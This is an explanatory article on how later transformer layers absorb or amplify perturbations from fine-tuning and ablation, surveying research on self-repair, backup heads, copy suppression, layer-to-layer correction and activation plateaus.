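# How later layers of a language model absorb or amplify changes made by fine-tuning

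## How a change travels through a transformer

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They compute each token with a stack of layers, commonly thirty or more, and each layer works on the output of the layers below it. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Later they often change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the model follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, states a corrected fact or stops revealing some piece of knowledge.

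Fine-tuning alters the output of the layers whose weights it changes. Later layers then receive different input, so their output shifts too. Sometimes this shift cancels part of the original change, and sometimes it adds to it. The result affects whether a corrected fact stays corrected and whether a refusal survives an attack. It also affects how far researchers can trust a standard experiment, in which they disable part of a model and look at the output to learn what that part does.

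### The residual stream and what writes to it

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. A lookup table, the embedding, turns the token into the vector's starting value. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting value and everything the layers so far have added, so information stays in it until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some parts of a model do this, because the direction they write is close to the opposite of the direction they read.

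A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP works at each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed direction multiplied by that number. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) gives the usual order, in which the heads read the stream and add to it, and the MLP then reads the sum and adds to it again. A "component" is anything that adds to the stream, from a single neuron to a whole MLP.

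Modern transformers also rescale the stream before each component reads it, and once more before the output, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out in their summary of the architecture. This step is normalization. One common form, RMSNorm, appears in McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, as

RMSNorm(z) = G · z / σ(z), where σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

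Here z is the stream, d is the number of entries in it and G holds learned constants, one per entry. Dividing by σ removes the stream's magnitude, so doubling every entry leaves the components' input unchanged. The effect of a disturbance on that input therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalized residual stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

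### Changing weights and changing activations

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) points out that the streams of the old and new models lie in the same space, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of layers or the width of the stream. Running both models on the same input and subtracting one stream from the other at any layer gives the perturbation at that layer.

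LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It freezes the original weights and learns an addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 65,536 trained parameters. Even with so few parameters, the addition can have a large effect on the residual stream.

Researchers also intervene on activations, the values a model computes during one run, without changing its weights. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with something that should carry no information about the input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model far from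 the states it normally enters, whereas mean and resample ablation delete only what varies between inputs. For example, suppose a head adds one vector whenever the text is English and another that depends on the city being discussed. Zero ablation removes both vectors, while mean ablation over English prompts removes only the information about the city.

The choice of ablation also affects normalization. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Among the tokens to which the head contributed most, zero ablation shrank the final residual stream on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Normalization then divided by a smaller number, so all the other components contributed more to the logits even though their outputs had not changed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026),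 in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three kinds of ablation on a single scale that runs from the full signal through no signal to the reversed signal. An ablation's position on this scale depends on the data, and experimenters usually don't check it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The language and sentence form don't affect the result because they are the same in both prompts. Copying a value from an altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the behaviour depends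 on the normal value, while copying a normal value into the altered run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. If either of two components can do a job alone, removing only one doesn't change the behaviour, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the removed component does not matter.

Stitching is patching between two checkpoints, or saved versions of one model. Sharma and Trivedi run both checkpoints on the same input, copy the residual stream at a chosen layer from the first into the second, and run the second's remaining layers, so that the first supplies the lower layers and the second the upper ones.

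### Direct and total effect

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If the normalization factor is held fixed, the unembedding acts on each output separately, so a token's logit is a sum of contributions, one per component (plus a constant in some models). A component's contribution is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when the component is altered and every later layer recomputes its output. Unlike the direct effect, the total effect includes influence that passes through later layers.

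A component's direct and total effects can differ widely. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measured the total effect of the 45 components of the language model Chinchilla with the largest direct effect on multiple-choice answers. Total effect was only loosely related to direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one attention head acted mainly through other heads. Such a gap is the usual evidence that later layers respond to an ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

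### Three parts of every perturbation

Let h be the original model's residual stream as it enters a given layer, where h includes all token positions because attention heads read from several of them. If F(h) is everything the layer adds, the stream leaves the layer as h + F(h).

Fine-tuning turns F into F + ΔF, where ΔF is what the new layer adds minus what the old layer would have added to the same input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the effect of fine-tuning on an MLP in the same way. Changes in lower layers have meanwhile shifted the stream from h to h + δ, so the fine-tuned model's stream leaves the layer as

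h + δ + F(h + δ) + ΔF(h + δ)

Subtracting the original model's h + F(h) gives the new perturbation:

new δ = δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + ΔF(h + δ)

This is exact for any transformer and any size of change. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) is the closest published work to it. It splits each fine-tuned layer's output into a pre-training component and a fine-tuning component, both computed on the fine-tuned model's residual stream.

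The perturbation δ passes through the layer unchanged, because layers only add to the residual stream. The bracketed term is the layer's response, which is the difference δ makes to the layer's original computation. Only this response can absorb or amplify δ, depending on whether it points against δ or along it. The term ΔF(h + δ) is the new change that this layer's own altered weights add.

A fresh write can happen to point against δ, which shrinks the perturbation even though the original computation has corrected nothing. Nuti and colleagues give a two-layer example in which the perturbation shrinks to zero. The stream starts at zero. In the original model, the first layer adds a vector v and the second adds a copy of its input, so the stream ends at 2v. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds 2v, which makes δ equal to v. The second layer's old computation now adds 2v instead of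 v, a response of v that amplifies the perturbation. But training has also given the second layer a fresh write of −2v. The final perturbation is v + v − 2v = 0, so comparing only the final streams would not reveal that fine-tuning had changed both layers.

How much the later layers' fresh write depends on δ, the perturbation from below, varies from model to model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) replaced a base model's late layers with those of a fine-tuned descendant, once on top of the base model's lower layers and once on top of the descendant's. It measured the effect on the logit of the token the descendant prefers minus the logit of the token the base model prefers. With OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematics, the replacement raised this difference on mathematical prompts by 3.43 with the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 with OpenMath2's.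 Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average gains were 0.76 with the base model's lower layers and 2.44 with the instruction-tuned model's. The late layers of OpenMath2 therefore had about the same effect with or without the perturbation, while those of the instruction-tuned models lost about two thirds of their effect without it.

For a small δ, the response is roughly proportional to δ, and a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian describes it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for whole layers of trained models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. A layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it can amplify one perturbation and absorb another. For a larger δ, the response is no longer proportional, for example because many neurons stay almost inactive until their input passes a threshold.

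The identity also limits how much δ can grow. If a layer's response is never longer than k times the length of δ, then δ can grow by a factor of at most 1 + k at that layer, apart from the fresh write. Over L layers these factors multiply to (1 + k)^L, which is about 21 for k = 0.1 and 32 layers. Nuti and colleagues prove a bound with a factor of this form on the final difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. Such a bound rules out only the most extreme growth, and it allows for complete absorption.

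The experiments described above can be sorted by which terms they leave in play:

| Experiment | Perturbation at the start | Fresh writes in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component | Replacement output minus original output | None |
| Adding noise to the stream | The noise | None |
| Editing the weights of one layer | That layer's fresh write | None |
| Fine-tuning every layer | The lowest layer's fresh write | One per layer |
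| Stitching: original model below, fine-tuned model above | Zero | One per layer |
| Stitching: fine-tuned model below, original model above | The full perturbation at that layer | None |

When an experiment ablates a component or adds noise at one layer, the later layers' weights stay the same, so their outputs change only because their inputs did. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights at every layer, so a layer's output can change because of its new input, its new weights, or both. Results from ablation or noise experiments may therefore not apply to fine-tuning.

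### Three measures of survival

Whether a perturbation has grown or shrunk depends on the measure used, which can be its absolute length, its length relative to that of the residual stream, or its effect on the output.

In a hypothetical example, the perturbation has length 1 at an early layer, where the stream has length 10. By the last layer, the perturbation has grown to 3 and the stream, which usually lengthens with depth, has grown to 100. Later layers have amplified the change threefold in absolute terms but absorbed most of it in relative terms, since its length has fallen from 10% to 3% of the stream's. The relative figure better indicates what the next component receives, because normalization divides by the stream's length.

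The effect on the output also depends on the perturbation's direction, so neither figure is enough to predict it. Suppose that the final normalization divides by length, and that the unembedding vectors for "Rome" and "Paris" differ by a vector of length 50. If a perturbation of length 3 in a stream of length 100 points in the direction from "Rome" to "Paris", it shifts the gap between the two logits by 3/100 × 50 = 1.5 in favor of "Paris". If "Rome" was ahead by 1, the model now answers "Paris". A perturbation of the same length at right angles to both unembedding vectors leaves the gap almost unchanged.

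Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturb the residual stream at an early layer and measure the absolute distance between the disturbed and undisturbed streams near the last layer. They also use cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length, and KL divergence, which compares the two sets of output probabilities. Their main result held under all three measures.

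The difference between the final streams and the share of the fine-tuning component do not always rise together. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with increasing numbers of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the first examples were added, the relative difference between the final streams of the original and fine-tuned models fell, while the share of the fine-tuning component, summed over all layers, rose. A change can also affect later tokens without changing the next one, because attention heads at later positions take input from the altered stream.

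### Four accounts of what later layers do

Researchers disagree about how later layers usually respond to a change. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda report that when a component drops out, others in later layers change their contributions and make up part of what is missing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's evidence suggests that later layers damp disturbances, so a small push to the stream has little effect further up unless it lies along a direction that is meaningful to the model. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians that suggest later layers amplify small changes, at least along a few directions. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later layers only apply fixed couplings. In their account, a unit that opposes an earlier signal always does so, and its opposition weakens when the signal fades, which can be mistaken for repair.

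## The view that later layers make up for what was removed

The idea that later layers repair damage goes back to a surprising finding in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model completes sentences that mention two people and stop just before one of their names. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop together and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Three heads in the later layers have the largest positive direct effect on this difference. At the last token, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

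### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This deleted the information about who should receive the drink, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little to the answer were now writing "Mary" to the output. The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and named them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied "John".

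Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads contribute. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise protects the answer, they ablated the name movers again and held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' contribution also grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

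Controls run by Gong and colleagues suggest that the response depends on which heads are missing, rather than being a general reaction to damage. They removed the name movers and ranked all other heads by how much each gained in importance. The known backup heads came out near the top. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth whose removal did similar harm. When they repeated the test with the 16 best matches instead of the name movers, the ranking found the backup heads no better than chance. With the name movers removed, the backup heads also kept about 80% of their gain in importance when the researchers fixed every normalization factor at its value in the intact model.

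### Copy suppression

GPT-2 Small also contains heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these heads, in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. The head acts when earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

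In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" activates the same head, which then lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. When the name movers are ablated, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less and the logit partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effect of every head downstream of the name movers before and after the ablation, and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

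Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" when the name movers are already copying it, and more when the name movers are missing. It is still unclear what they detect. Editing the name movers' output along the unembedding vector of "Mary" hardly affected most backup heads, so they seem to respond to something else in that output.

### The Hydra effect

These results came from one kind of sentence in one small model, GPT-2. Its developers had trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without any one of them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues later found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that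 grows new heads when it loses one.

Their experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn at the final token, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token before and after the ablation. The total compensation is the sum of these differences.

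In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the preferred token lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where that effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation from prompt to prompt. Attention layers supplied much of the compensation after early ablations, while MLPs supplied almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23.

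The 70% refers to the logit of a single token on factual-recall prompts. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also replace the information that the ablated layer would have passed to other components.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers and selected prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For the earlier example of a head that adds 0.5 to a logit but costs only 0.2 when removed, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The value can also be negative. For a head that was helping, this means that the ablation caused further damage downstream.

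They resample-ablated every head in turn, using a million tokens of text for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and somewhat fewer for others, including Llama-7B. Because each head matters on only a small share of tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of different sizes and families.

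The amount of repair varies widely around the average. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for selected heads of Pythia-410M, repair for the same head ranged from almost none on some tokens to far more than the head's direct effect on others. When repair exceeds the direct effect, the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. One head in layer 20 had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect barely predicted what happened when the head was ablated. A fixed rule such as "later layers restore 70% of what is lost" therefore doesn't hold across heads, and holds even less across tokens.

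Because later layers repair the damage only partly, researchers can still use ablation to find the important parts of a model. Components differ so widely in importance that an important one will usually stand out even if repair shrinks its measured effect by a sizeable fraction. Ablation is more likely to mislead in borderline cases and in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

### Repair through normalization

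Some self-repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. Let r be the final residual stream, S the number by which normalization divides it, and u the unembedding vector of the correct token, with the learned constants of normalization multiplied in. The token's logit is r·u/S. Ablating a head in the last layer changes r by ΔH and S to S′. If no other component responds, the new logit is

(r + ΔH)·u/S′ = (S/S′)·(r·u/S) + (S/S′)·(ΔH·u/S) = (S/S′)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

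Subtracting the old logit gives the formula of Rushing and Nanda:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which counts as self-repair of 0.29.

Normalization also raises the logits of other tokens, in proportion to their size. A competitor with a logit of 5 rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so the correct token's lead over it recovers by 0.20 rather than 0.30. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, normalization raises both by nearly the same amount and barely changes the gap between them.

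This mechanism works only if the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, which it usually does. A head that helps predict a token tends to write in the same direction as other components, while an unrelated replacement does not. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalization compensated for about 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide. The result led them to suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of pushing a model into states that no real input would produce, though they had at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful.

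### Erasure that stops

Other repair comes from units that normally cancel part of an earlier signal. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes x and also the neuron's −0.7x, because the neuron no longer has that output to respond to. The logit drops by 0.3x, so self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x, even though no component has taken over what the head did. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression produces repair in the same way, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this kind of explanation to self-repair in general.

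A few neurons often account for much of this repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the strongest repairing neuron in the last MLP restored 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the layer also shifted slightly, and many of these shifts cancelled one another, so anti-erasure in a handful of neurons is only part of an MLP's response to an ablation.

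### Why models would repair themselves

It is surprising that models learn to compensate for ablated heads, since nobody ablates heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models with backups. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that the Hydra effect emerges in toy models and links it to hierarchical structure in the training data.

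Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the explanation that repair is a by-product of the model's ordinary computation. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal stays in the stream and the second never appears, so the next head able to copy the name does so instead.

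Several observations fit this explanation. On ordinary text, the backup heads of GPT-2 Small sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which contains the request but not the name movers' output. When Rushing and Nanda took a head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium and added three times its own output to its input, its direct effect fell, as it should if the output includes a "done" signal. The direct effects of some other heads rose instead.

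A cruder test supports the same conclusion. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that not every layer depends on the exact output of the layer before it.

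Other evidence counts against the hypothesis, at least as an account of the whole model. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tried. They propose four stages of processing: assembling tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the result, so a head in the last stage would be a poor substitute for one in the first. Wang and colleagues' circuit also has a fixed order of steps, since the name movers need earlier heads to steer them away from the repeated name.

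Rushing and Nanda add that they saw no sign of repair for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They describe this as anecdotal, and later results from Gong and colleagues cast some doubt on it. In each of eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues' method picked out additional heads that helped explain how the model responds to damaged induction circuits, and did so better than random heads.

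### Correction between neighbouring layers

Ablation studies don't show whether later layers also counteract earlier ones in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 conference paper) found that they do. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2. The vectors from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned.

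The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), most strongly in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked it, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, and the two effects are best treated as separate. Models learn the correction during pre-training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of its training, but some after 21%.

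A negative similarity could arise without one layer reacting to the other, for instance if both respond to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before passing the stream to the next layer. The next layer's opposition increased roughly in proportion. When they removed the output, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in the direction of the missing output. This looks like the Hydra effect, though the researchers warn that it may have a separate cause.

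They also used the Jacobian to see which parts of the output the next layer opposes. The strongest directions fell into two groups. In one, the next layer responded to a unit of input with about −1, which cancels a perturbation δ. In the other, it responded with about +0.5, which enlarges δ to about 1.5δ.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes some of them. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the two that are wrong. This would explain why correction is frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, and why it becomes more frequent later in a long text. They say they have not tested the idea directly.

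### Less repair in larger models

Most of the early evidence came from models that are tiny by current standards. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether repair keeps up as models grow. They returned to the sentences about Mary and John and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name. Their accounting splits the outcome exactly:

fall in logit difference = direct effect lost − reduced suppression − change in all other components − effect of normalization

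In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced copy suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and most of the rest from normalization.

Gupta and colleagues then did comparable damage to six Pythia models. They also repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model. A negative number in the table means the correct name's lead grew.

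| Pythia model | Direct effect lost | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smallest models made up for the whole loss and slightly more. In the two largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that small models suppress the correct name more strongly to begin with, by 1.1 logits at 410M compared with 0.2 at 12B, so they have more suppression to release. Backup heads still respond in the 12B model, where freezing them increases the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But Gupta and colleagues found that the changes across all the remaining heads added up to a small total, possibly because some heads now counteract the others.

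Size can't be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third. They ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts rather than selected heads on sentences about names, and the models also differ. How much a large current model repairs on other tasks is unknown.

### What the view predicts for fine-tuning

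These researchers did not fine-tune their models, but their results suggest that when a fine-tuned change δ passes through later layers that still have their original weights, those layers' response should point against δ and absorb part of it.

The prediction is clearest when the change weakens something that the model already does. The closest experiment tested quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights to a small number of levels. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings, and left the other weights unchanged. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up 68% of the loss. With better settings, 55% of the damage reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. An edit that weakens a few heads should therefore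 have a much smaller effect at the output than at the heads themselves in a small model, but only a slightly smaller one in a large model. Training that silences the usual source of a piece of knowledge might also leave a backup that can supply it.

For a change that adds something new, the prediction depends on whether the same mechanisms work in reverse. The scaling experiment of Patrawala and colleagues suggests that they can, since doubling a layer's output increased the next layer's opposition. If fine-tuning made early layers more confident that a word will recur, copy-suppressing heads should suppress it more strongly. A new signal that increases the stream's norm would also lower the existing logits through normalization. However, Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition weakens once the earlier layer's output exceeds about twice its normal size. They suggest that this is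 why researchers who steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the stream sometimes need up to ten times the feature's highest natural value. Later layers might therefore cancel a small change but not a larger one of the same kind.

The depth of a change should also matter, because a change in the last layers has few layers after it that could respond. How the change is made should matter too. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the error at the output, after any self-repair, so it can keep enlarging a change or retrain the later layers until the output is right. Self-repair would then show up as internal changes larger than the new behaviour seems to need. Self-repair should matter most for edits confined to a few layers, because these don't alter how the later layers respond.

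## The view that later layers pull disturbed activations back

An ablation removes something from the residual stream. Researchers have also done the opposite, pushing the stream away from its normal value and measuring how much the output changes. The output often changes very little until the push passes a certain size, then changes abruptly. The range of small pushes over which later layers hardly respond is called an activation plateau. Some researchers take plateaus as a sign that later layers pull a disturbed stream back towards states the model normally enters. If they do, later layers should also absorb small changes from fine-tuning.

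### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel gave an early report of plateaus in GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). While the model read ordinary web text, they took the residual stream activation at an early layer, rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector instead of a real activation, they found no plateau.

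Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the stream from one real activation to another. They ran a model on two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the two streams at that word after the first layer, A and B, and replaced A with A + α(B − A), raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps. The final stream at first stayed close to the first prompt's, then jumped somewhere in the middle and stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues call the areas on either side of the jump stable regions. When the last words were close in meaning, as in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final stream changed steadily, and they infer that such prompts share a region.

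They then repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Models with random weights showed an almost steady change. The jumps appeared during training and became steeper as it went on. They were also steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. That exception may depend on the version or the method, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

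These curves show distance relative to the gap between the two final streams, so a flat stretch shows only that small pushes grow much less than large ones. It doesn't prove that a push has shrunk in absolute terms.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the effect. Every layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little steeper, so plateaus were clearest when the push came early and many layers followed. Holding each MLP's output at its average over all the mixtures of A and B removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention heads changed little. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalization, so they don't require the rescaling that accounts for some self-repair. The MLPs' Jacobians became much larger at the jump, which means that MLPs that hardly respond to a push in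 the middle of a plateau respond strongly near its edge.

### Why crowded representations would need correction

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about how models store information. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a model represents as a direction in the residual stream. A stream with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Many researchers think that models fit in far more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. However, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it, an error called interference. If the directions for "French" and "legal text" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a French recipe gives a reading of 0.1 for "legal text" instead of 0.

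Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analyzed how a network can compute new features from overlapping ones. Their basic operation is a logical AND, which might combine "French" and "legal text" into "French legal text". They proved that a single layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, if few features are active at once. But each result has some error from interference, and the next layer uses these results as inputs, so the error can grow exponentially with depth.

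Their solution is to follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which receives features with an interference of at most ε and reduces that interference to at most ε/c, where c is a large number. Suppose each computing layer triples the interference. Without correction, an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 1 after five layers, and it is then impossible to tell whether a feature is present. If a correction layer divides the error by three after each computing layer, the error returns to 0.01 each time, however deep the network is.

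Correction is possible because each feature in this theory is either absent (0) or present (1). A layer can therefore round a reading of 0.1 down to 0 and a reading of 0.9 up to 1. Rounding removes small changes to readings near 0 or 1, but its output changes sharply in between, which would produce a plateau with a steep edge. The effect of a push should also depend on its direction. A push of length 1 along one feature changes that feature's reading by 1. A push of the same length spread evenly over 100 features at right angles to one another changes each reading by only 0.1, and rounding removes all of it.

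The theory shows that such networks can exist. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee training will find them, and the evidence from small trained networks is mixed. One network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) traced its advantage to noise that the network's design had mixed into the training targets. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) trained a network without that noise, using an objective that punishes large errors more heavily, and obtained one that shares neurons roughly as the theory describes. That network has a single layer of neurons, so it can't show whether correction develops between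 layers.

Hänni and colleagues themselves call plateaus weak evidence of error correction. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition might not be needed to explain the results, but thought that some form of error correction still was.

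### A test with mixtures of directions

A more specific prediction is that later layers respond more to a push along a feature than to other pushes of the same size. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing one real activation towards another had more effect than pushing it in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline that might explain much of the difference.

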